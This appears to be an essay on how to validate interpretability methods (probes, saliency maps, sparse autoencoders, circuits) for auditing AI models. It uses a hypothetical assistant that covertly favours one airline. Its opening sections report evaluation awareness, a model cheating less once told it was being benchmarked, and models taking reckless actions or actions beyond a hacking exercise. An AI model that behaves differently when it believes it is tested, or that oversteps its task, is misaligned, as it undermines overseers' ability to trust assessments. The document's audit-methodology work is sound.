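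Developers have used white-box methods most prominently to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning can't rule out awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. Its author, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

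This objection is sound because the score includes the causal claim that awareness shaped a choice, and the judge infers that claim from readouts. To test it, researchers would have to suppress the awareness and see whether the model chooses differently. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on an earlier model.

### Release decisions and the rules

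Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the company's case about misalignment as numbered claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in most situations. Four subclaims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. White-box analysis is one of several methods in that assessment. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic conceded that the new model's assessment was somewhat weaker evidence than the previous model's because staff had used the new model less. It left its confidence in the main claims largely unchanged because each had "several convergent subclaims". Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, again rated the risk of catastrophe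 from misalignment as low and referred readers to the August report.

White-box findings were thus only part of the case for release. Behavioural evidence had more visible influence. In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests that outside evaluators had caught but its own evaluations had missed.

Outside review of the argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the text of the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers with this level of access can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported findings, but they can't rerun a probe or test it on a model with a planted behaviour.

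OpenAI visibly relies on evidence from outputs. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Because this reasoning is text, reading it requires no access to activations. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The same warning applies to a probe that finds nothing.

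The rules that Anthropic cites concern how developers assess and reduce risk. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings, but this commitment does not specify white-box evidence. A separate compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the classification may mean little if the benchmarks fail to capture that risk. An interpretability score used to classify models would need the same scrutiny.

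### From a low score to a release

Suppose an auditor of Wayfarer writes, "The probe found no deception, so release the model." Kane's method is to split such an argument into steps and examine the weakest. This argument has four steps: from activations to a score, from the score to deception, from the test prompts to deployment, and from the absence of deception to the decision to release. If the auditor is 90% confident of each step, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

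Someone has to decide which layer the probe reads, how to combine its readings over a whole reply, and what counts as a low score. If those choices are arbitrary, another auditor could get a different result from the same activations. The auditor may also have run the probe on an earlier version of Wayfarer, in which case the score applies to a model that nobody plans to release.

A low score may also have an explanation other than honesty. The probe may miss misleading omissions, or Wayfarer may represent deception in a form the probe can't read. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised, so it takes a magnet to tell them apart. It would not be enough for auditors to agree that the score means honesty, either, because several people can agree on a poor interpretation. *Rigor in AI* (2025) judges an interpretation by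 whether it is credible given the evidence.

The step to deployment currently looks especially weak. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but they suggest that a probe could correctly detect good conduct in a recognisable test without predicting how the model behaves elsewhere.

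A model can also behave differently because the task is new. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low. The UK AI Security Institute later gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate does not carry over to ordinary use, because the institute ran its tests without the cyber safeguards of generally available models. But the result shows how much a model's behaviour in one set of tests can differ from an assessment based on another. Anthropic's own audit covered very long tasks and several agents working together only thinly, and the company considers some behaviours too rare to characterise with any feasible number of tests.

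Even if Wayfarer never deceives anyone, that alone doesn't justify releasing it. It might sincerely deny its preference and still steer customers to Aldera. A model that conceals nothing can also still be careless. The June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to meet a user's goals, and Anthropic added that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive.

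The decision also needs a standard set in advance, because an auditor who hasn't said what score would stop the release can explain away any score afterwards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that developers collect a lot of data and then decide by feel whether a new model crosses a risk threshold. He still thinks most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively accepts that misalignment risk is low. His criticism covers all risk assessment, but it applies especially to white-box scores, which have no familiar scale.

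### Standards from within the field

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretability claim must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use it to evaluate a model. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and under small changes, and predictive if it forecasts what the model will do in new conditions.

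Their main example is a translation model that renders "the doctor" in Spanish with the masculine "el". In the simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose "el". The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model assigns gender by profession, or it might detect men, in which case the model reproduces the gender given in the text. Both readings fit all the training data, and repeating the analysis won't show which is correct. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would, because it should respond only if it detects men.

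Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, and none meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the training data. In one case they cite, a feature linked to refusal in chat data did not generalise to ordinary web text. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts labelled by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. The ratings are broad judgements of whole families, so a particular probe could do better or worse.

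Much of this overlaps with psychometrics. Cronbach and Meehl also required claims that observations could contradict, and psychometricians would count forecasts of new behaviour as predictive evidence. But Lee and colleagues use "reproducible" for both repeated runs and changed conditions, which psychologists would want to report separately. A probe could give identical readings on the same prompts and fail when customers write in Portuguese. Lee and colleagues also don't make discriminant evidence a separate requirement, although they criticise features that affect several behaviours at once. The larger difference is that they judge a claim about the model, whereas psychometricians validate an interpretation for a particular use. A claim about Wayfarer's airline-name feature could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive without helping anyone decide whether to release Wayfarer.

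Other researchers want to judge interpretability by *actionability*, meaning how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They assess how concrete an insight is and whether anyone has validated it. This is closer to psychologists' concern with use and consequences, and a method that produces interesting features but never changes an audit would score poorly. Yet a false finding can also prompt a decision, such as retraining Wayfarer to remove a preference it never had. Actionability therefore needs to be combined with evidence that the finding is true and that auditors couldn't have reached it with less effort.

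Reproducibility is the easiest of these standards to check, because researchers can rerun a method without first agreeing on what deception is.

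## Testing for repeatability and for false findings

A method cannot support a claim about a model if its results change from run to run, or if it would produce the same results on a model that had learned nothing. Researchers can test for both faults without knowing what is hidden in the target model, so it makes sense to run these tests first.

### True score and error

Psychometricians treat an observed score X as the sum T + E, where T is the *true score* and E is error. The true score is the average that someone would get from a very large number of equivalent measurements. It can still be an inaccurate measure of the construct, as when a bathroom scale always reads too high.

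If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up. The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

r = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Nobody can observe T, so researchers usually estimate r by correlating two equivalent sets of measurements. Suppose Wayfarer's engineers have 50 versions of the assistant and average a favouritism probe's reading for each version over 100 prompts. They repeat this with 100 new prompts of the same kind, and the two sets of averages correlate at 0.6. About 60% of the variance in the averages then comes from differences between the versions, and the other 40% from the choice of prompts.

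Using more prompts helps. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of a measurement that is k times as long:

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the prompts raises the reliability from 0.6 to (2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. When the engineers add up k sets of readings, the true scores reinforce one another, so their variance grows by a factor of k². Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of k. Each further increase in prompts helps less, and the engineers would need six times the original number to reach 0.9.

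The formula assumes that the new prompts are equivalent to the old ones and that their errors are independent, so a hundred rewordings of one request would add little. More prompts also can't remove an error that affects every reading, such as a fault in how the engineers trained the probe.

Unreliability limits every later test of validity, because a score's expected correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, the expected correlation is at most about 0.77. A probe that correlates weakly with Wayfarer's behaviour may therefore be measuring the right thing noisily.

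The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the 50 versions were nearly identical, Var(T) would be small and r would be low, even if the probe's errors stayed the same. An auditor judging a single model may care more about the *standard error of measurement*, which is the standard deviation of E. If the averages in the example have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.6), or about 6.3 points, and doubling the number of prompts reduces it to about 4.5. With a standard error of either size, a reading 3 points below the threshold for release is weak evidence that Wayfarer is really below it.

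### What to vary

An estimate of reliability covers only the sources of error that the researcher allowed to change. For interpretability methods, at least four are worth changing:

- **Prompts.** The auditor replaces the test prompts with others of the same kind.
- **Random seeds.** A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a probe's starting weights or the order of its training examples.
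- **Ablation method.** To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution. Researchers can set its activations to zero, to their average, or to values from another prompt, and each choice can suggest a different circuit.
- **Dictionary.** An SAE trained again on the same activations may learn different features.

A method can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. Many gradient-based saliency methods involve no random choices, so an auditor who runs one twice on the same prompt will get identical maps and learn nothing about its reliability.

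### Reliability statistics for saliency maps

Researchers compare saliency methods using metrics meant to measure how well a saliency map reflects the model's computation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies psychometric statistics to three such metrics. The first deletes an image's pixels in order, starting with those scored most relevant in the map, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. A good map should make confidence fall quickly. The second starts with the least relevant pixels, so a good map should make confidence fall slowly. The third, called faithfulness, deletes single pixels and correlates each change in confidence with that pixel's score in the map.

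They tested four saliency methods on 10,000 small photographs and one image classifier. For comparison they added an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and never consults the classifier. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the methods from best to worst, and measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

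An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest alpha Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, for the metric that deletes the most relevant pixels first. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector ranking consistently low across images. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37. It dropped to 0.13 when the researchers replaced deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. For faithfulness, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

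The metrics also gave conflicting rankings. SHAP and gradient × input ranked near the top when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but below the edge detector when the least relevant were replaced first. A metric meant to measure faithfulness to the model therefore ranked both methods below a filter that ignores the model. Changing only the replacement colour also affected the scores, which correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77 across the two versions of the same metric.

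Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one classifier, so their results show that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. The metrics' averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but the scores for individual images varied widely, and earlier papers had reported only the averages. A researcher can use an average to judge which method does better overall. An auditor who wants to know why Wayfarer wrote a particular reply relies on one map, and the average doesn't show whether that map is accurate.

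### Shifting features and circuits

Scores for SAEs have a similar problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, five times on the same SAE with different seeds. One test, which trains small probes on a few SAE features, averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Another removes the features that matter most to one probe and checks whether this reduces that probe's performance more than that of unrelated probes. With 50 features removed, it averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. If two SAEs are each tested once, their scores must be about 3.93 standard deviations apart to give 95% confidence that the SAEs differ. For the second test, that is 0.083, almost as large as the average score.

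Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each. On nine of the benchmark's settings, a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher who had trained each variant only once would have chosen among them largely by luck.

The features an SAE learns also change between training runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists high sensitivity to training settings and starting weights among the known faults of SAEs, and cites Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If the engineers train five SAEs on Wayfarer's activations and find an "airline brand names" feature in all five but a "covert promotion" feature in only one, they have more reason to rely on the first, though the second isn't necessarily wrong.

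*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that minor experimental choices affect which circuit a researcher finds. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, so finding one circuit that works is weak evidence that it is the only one. Such searches are feasible only in very small networks, so they don't show how many rival circuits a large language model contains.

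### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

A method can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless for auditing, as the edge detector is. Researchers can test whether a result depends on what the model has learned by running the method on a model that has learned nothing. If the method produces the same result there, the original finding is false, at least if it was a claim about the effects of training.

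Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests of saliency methods on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it was more than 95% accurate on those images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it was no better than chance on new images. A saliency method that reflects the relation between images and labels should produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

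| Method | What it computes | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the output responds to a small change in each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, combined into a coarse map | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | A gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |
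| Guided GradCAM | The GradCAM map multiplied by the guided backpropagation map | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values | The map looks similar, but the signs of its scores change |

The last row shows why looking at the maps is not enough. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the correlation between its pixel rankings and those of the original map, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Multiplying a gradient by the image puts the image into the map, so a viewer who sees a bird may mistake it for an explanation of why the network recognised one.

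Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail the tests cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its faults. They also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. They derived this mathematically for a simple one-layer network, where the gradient at each pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units at an edge differs from that in a uniform area, even if the weights are random.

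Three years after the original test, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to name the shape, a network trained to name the digit, and a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps were visibly different from the random network's. The plain gradient also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

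This is a good reason not to reject a method outright after one failure. When a photograph contains a single object, a map that reflects the model's computation may highlight much the same pixels as one that only traces edges. But the original result still matters to anyone who uses guided backpropagation on such photographs, because the map looks nearly the same for a trained network as for a scrambled one. Engineers should therefore run the check on the kind of input the audit will use. If a saliency map highlights the airline's name, "Aldera", in a prompt for Wayfarer, they should scramble Wayfarer's weights and see whether the name is still highlighted, which could happen because it is rare. They should also try prompts in which the name is irrelevant to the answer.

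### Control tasks for probes

A probe can produce a false finding in a different way, because it is itself a trained model. With enough flexibility and data, it can learn a task from activations that only identify the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this using labels that the language model could not have learned.

They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get label 12. Nothing about English would help a probe predict that, so it has to memorise the label of each word. They defined

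selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy. But the large neural network could memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it could identify parts of speech, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding which word another word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better with random labels than with real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, a popular way to stop neural networks from memorising, did not reliably help.

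Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help a probe even if that layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

The design of the control task has drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score for parts of speech. Selectivity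 ranked it as the worst probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, the control score partly reflects the model, not only the probe's capacity to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring *description length* instead. This is roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. It takes fewer bits when the property is easy to read from the activations than when the labels have to be memorised. According to the paper, this avoids the tuning of probe settings that selectivity requires.

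Researchers still use controls despite these criticisms, which concern the choice of control. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the AUROC with the real labels. The difference was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

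Wayfarer's engineers could design a similar control by tossing a coin for each airline to decide whether every reply recommending it is labelled "favoured" or "not favoured". If the favouritism probe learned these random labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones might come from recognising airlines' names.

### Sparse autoencoders without a trained model

An SAE has no labels to shuffle, so researchers have to randomise the model it is trained on or the SAE itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the words marked in new texts were the ones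 on which the feature was active. A high AUROC on this task is supposed to mean that the feature is interpretable.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was larger in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear gap. As a stricter control, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell to about chance. An SAE can therefore find something in a model with random weights, as long as the same word always enters the network as the same numbers.

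In models with randomized weights, SAEs mostly find features that respond to individual words. One such feature in a 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "small" and another, much deeper in the network, to "tasks". These features are easy to describe, so they score well for interpretability. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but not in the randomized models. They conclude that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average interpretability score does not show that they do.

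Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and never changed during training. In another, the random part was the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. These crippled SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures:

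| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which is enough to learn something. Still, we would expect a wider gap if the standard measures detected whether an SAE had found the model's own features.

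An experiment with artificial activations supports this interpretation. The researchers built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This matters for audits because a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may depend on features that are seldom active.

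### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Experiments that intervene on a model can produce false findings, even though they test what the activations do. *Causal abstraction* uses such experiments to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network can pass this test without implementing the algorithm.

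One of their tests uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then picks the right one. To test whether a network does this, a researcher trains an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites the activations so that one block of numbers represents the order of the names. The researcher runs the network on one sentence, replaces that block with its value from another sentence, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of new examples on which the network produces the name that the algorithm predicts.

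The result depends on how flexible the map is. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds:

- An *identity map* assigns individual neurons to the algorithm's variables without transforming them. It generally gave the worst results, even on trained networks.
- A *linear map* rotates or reflects the activations. In the largest model they tested, it came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task.
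- A *non-linear map* is a neural network in its own right. With eight layers, it was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

So flexible non-linear maps fail the random-network check, while linear maps largely pass it in these experiments. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network in a separate task, which was to judge whether two pairs of inputs match in the same way.

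Sutter and colleagues also prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto every network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can produce every possible output. It shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their experiments are more worrying for practitioners because the maps were learned from some examples and tested on others.

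Restricting researchers to linear maps would avoid the problem, but there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. This dilemma, which gives the paper its title, closely resembles the choice between simple and flexible probes and has no general solution yet. An auditor can at least choose the type of map before seeing the results, fit the same type to a scrambled copy of the model, and report both accuracies.

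### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

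The comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair. The fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's activations do contain information about its input words, and words like "awful" help to predict a bad review. The probe detected real information, but it would be false to conclude that BERT had *learned* to represent sentiment.

To guard against such conclusions, the paper proposes a hypothesis test. The researcher chooses a statistic that measures how well the explanation works, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained model. The next step is to make B copies of the model with new random weights, repeat the whole analysis on each and count how many do at least as well. The estimated p-value is

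p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on Wayfarer is 90% accurate, and the engineers repeat the analysis on 20 scrambled copies. If none reaches 90%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p = 2/21, or about 0.095. So 20 copies are barely enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test changed the conclusions of ordinary probing experiments. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on 20 randomised copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test in the middle layers, where earlier work had also found the most grammatical information. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from a Pythia model's activations. The randomised copies kept the trained model's token embeddings but had random weights elsewhere.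 Probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on these copies only in the later layers.

As the third experiment illustrates, the researcher has to decide what to randomise. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference. Randomising everything except the initial token values tests whether the later layers added anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations are related to the property at all. A probe on a random network can legitimately pass this last test.

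### Many explanations for the same data

Méloux and colleagues argue that false findings and unstable results both arise because many explanations often fit the data equally well. A statistical model is *identifiable* if different values of its parameters always predict different data (θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′). Otherwise, no amount of data can show which value is correct.

They apply this idea to interpretability by asking researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer about the model, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to score wrong answers. The best explanation has the smallest expected error over those questions. If two substantially different explanations tie for the smallest error, the task is not identifiable, and the choice between them depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed.

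Redundancy in the network is one source of ties. Say Wayfarer has two separate pathways that raise the score of Aldera's flights, one triggered by the airline's name and the other by its flight codes. If either is enough to produce the preference, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the behaviour. A procedure that always starts its search in the same place would find the same circuit every time, so its reliability would be perfect despite the tie. Testing on more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two circuits, because both would keep passing.

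Engineers can distinguish between these explanations by disabling the pathways. If they disable the first pathway and the preference remains, they know that this pathway is not the whole explanation. If they disable both and the preference disappears, they have evidence that the two pathways together account for it. Méloux and colleagues recommend asking questions that can distinguish between rival explanations and setting tighter limits on which explanations are allowed. They also want researchers to report a range of plausible explanations rather than just one, as clinical researchers report a confidence interval.

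A tie between two circuits does not matter if both lead to the same answer to every question an auditor will ask. The paper itself defends a pragmatic view on which a network has no single correct explanation. But developers often want to act on an explanation, and then a tie can matter. A developer who removes the first pathway and announces that Wayfarer no longer favours Aldera is relying on a claim that the original evidence could not support.

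### Why passing is a low bar

Any claim that a model has learned something needs to be checked against a scrambled network, because if that network gives the same result, training can't explain it. Other claims can be true even if the scrambled network gives the same result. For example, a probe may be able to identify which airline a prompt mentions from a scrambled network's activations, and it would still be true that the activations contain the airline's name.

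Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call the elimination of dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar". Comparing a trained network with a random one is an easy test to pass, because the two differ in almost every way. Passing it shows that the result depends on training, but Wayfarer's training also taught it grammar, politeness and the style of travel brochures. A trained copy without the preference is a much closer comparison, since it has learned those things too.

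Repeatable scores can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin notes that an arbitrary function of an SAE's features could give consistent scores. To check for this problem, Chanin trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. One of the benchmark's tests measures how well removing features corrects a biased probe. When the test removed many features at once, its scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality.

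The favouritism probe that actually responds to advertising language could still give nearly identical readings on fresh prompts and across seeds, score far better on the real labels than on coin-toss labels, and score higher on Wayfarer than on 99 scrambled copies of it, for a p-value of 0.01. The engineers would discover the mistake only by comparing the probe with a different kind of evidence, such as Wayfarer's choices between flights.

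## Testing whether different methods agree, and on the right thing

Campbell and Fiske devised the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to collect both convergent evidence (different methods agree about one trait) and discriminant evidence (one method gives different results for different traits). Researchers measure several traits with several methods and record in a single table how closely each pair of measurements agrees.

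### How to read the matrix

Suppose the engineers study two tasks that Wayfarer performs, choosing an airline and adding up a fare. They search for the circuit behind each task with two methods. The first patches every connection and measures the effect, and the second estimates those effects from gradients. To compare the four resulting circuits they use the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

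J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits of 100 connections share 75, J = 75/125 = 0.60. If they share 40, J = 40/160 = 0.25. Two random sets of 100 connections from a network of 10,000 would share about one connection on average, so J would be about 0.005.

With invented numbers, a matrix that passes might look like this:

| | Airline, patching | Fare, patching | Airline, gradient | Fare, gradient |
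|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, patching | (0.85) | | | |
| Fare, patching | 0.20 | (0.82) | | |
| Airline, gradient | **0.60** | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Fare, gradient | 0.12 | **0.55** | 0.25 | (0.78) |

The values in brackets compare two runs of one method on the same task with fresh prompts, so they measure reliability. The bold values compare different methods on the same task, so they are the convergent evidence. The values 0.20 and 0.25 compare one method's circuits for different tasks. The values 0.10 and 0.12 compare different methods' circuits for different tasks.

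The engineers first check the reliabilities, which should be the highest values in the table according to the summary of Campbell and Fiske's criteria in *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025). The bold values should then be well above chance, and above the values for circuits that differ in both respects. They should also exceed the values for one method on different tasks. Otherwise the choice of method affects the result more than the task does. This matrix passes every check, but the next one, also invented, does not:

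| | Airline, patching | Fare, patching | Airline, gradient | Fare, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, patching | (0.85) | | | |
| Fare, patching | 0.60 | (0.82) | | |
| Airline, gradient | **0.25** | 0.18 | (0.80) | |
| Fare, gradient | 0.15 | **0.20** | 0.55 | (0.78) |

The reliabilities are the same as before, so rerunning the methods would have revealed nothing. But the patching method's circuits for two unrelated tasks overlap by 0.60, while the two methods' circuits for choosing an airline overlap by only 0.25. Each circuit reflects the method that found it more than the task it is supposed to explain. An auditor who presented one of them as "the circuit behind the favouritism" would largely be listing components that the method selects for any task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a method could get a perfect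 overlap score by always returning the same circuit.

The low bold values mean that either at least one method is selecting the wrong components, or several circuits can do the task and each method tends to find a different one. Wayfarer may use the same components for both tasks, but that wouldn't fully explain the table, because both methods should then find those components and every value would be high.

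### Saliency methods

Saliency methods were the first to be compared in this way on a large scale. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of a single prediction. They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a classifier of news articles, they compared the 11 words that each pair of methods scored highest and calculated the share that had the same rank in both lists. For most pairs, the share was below 0.1.

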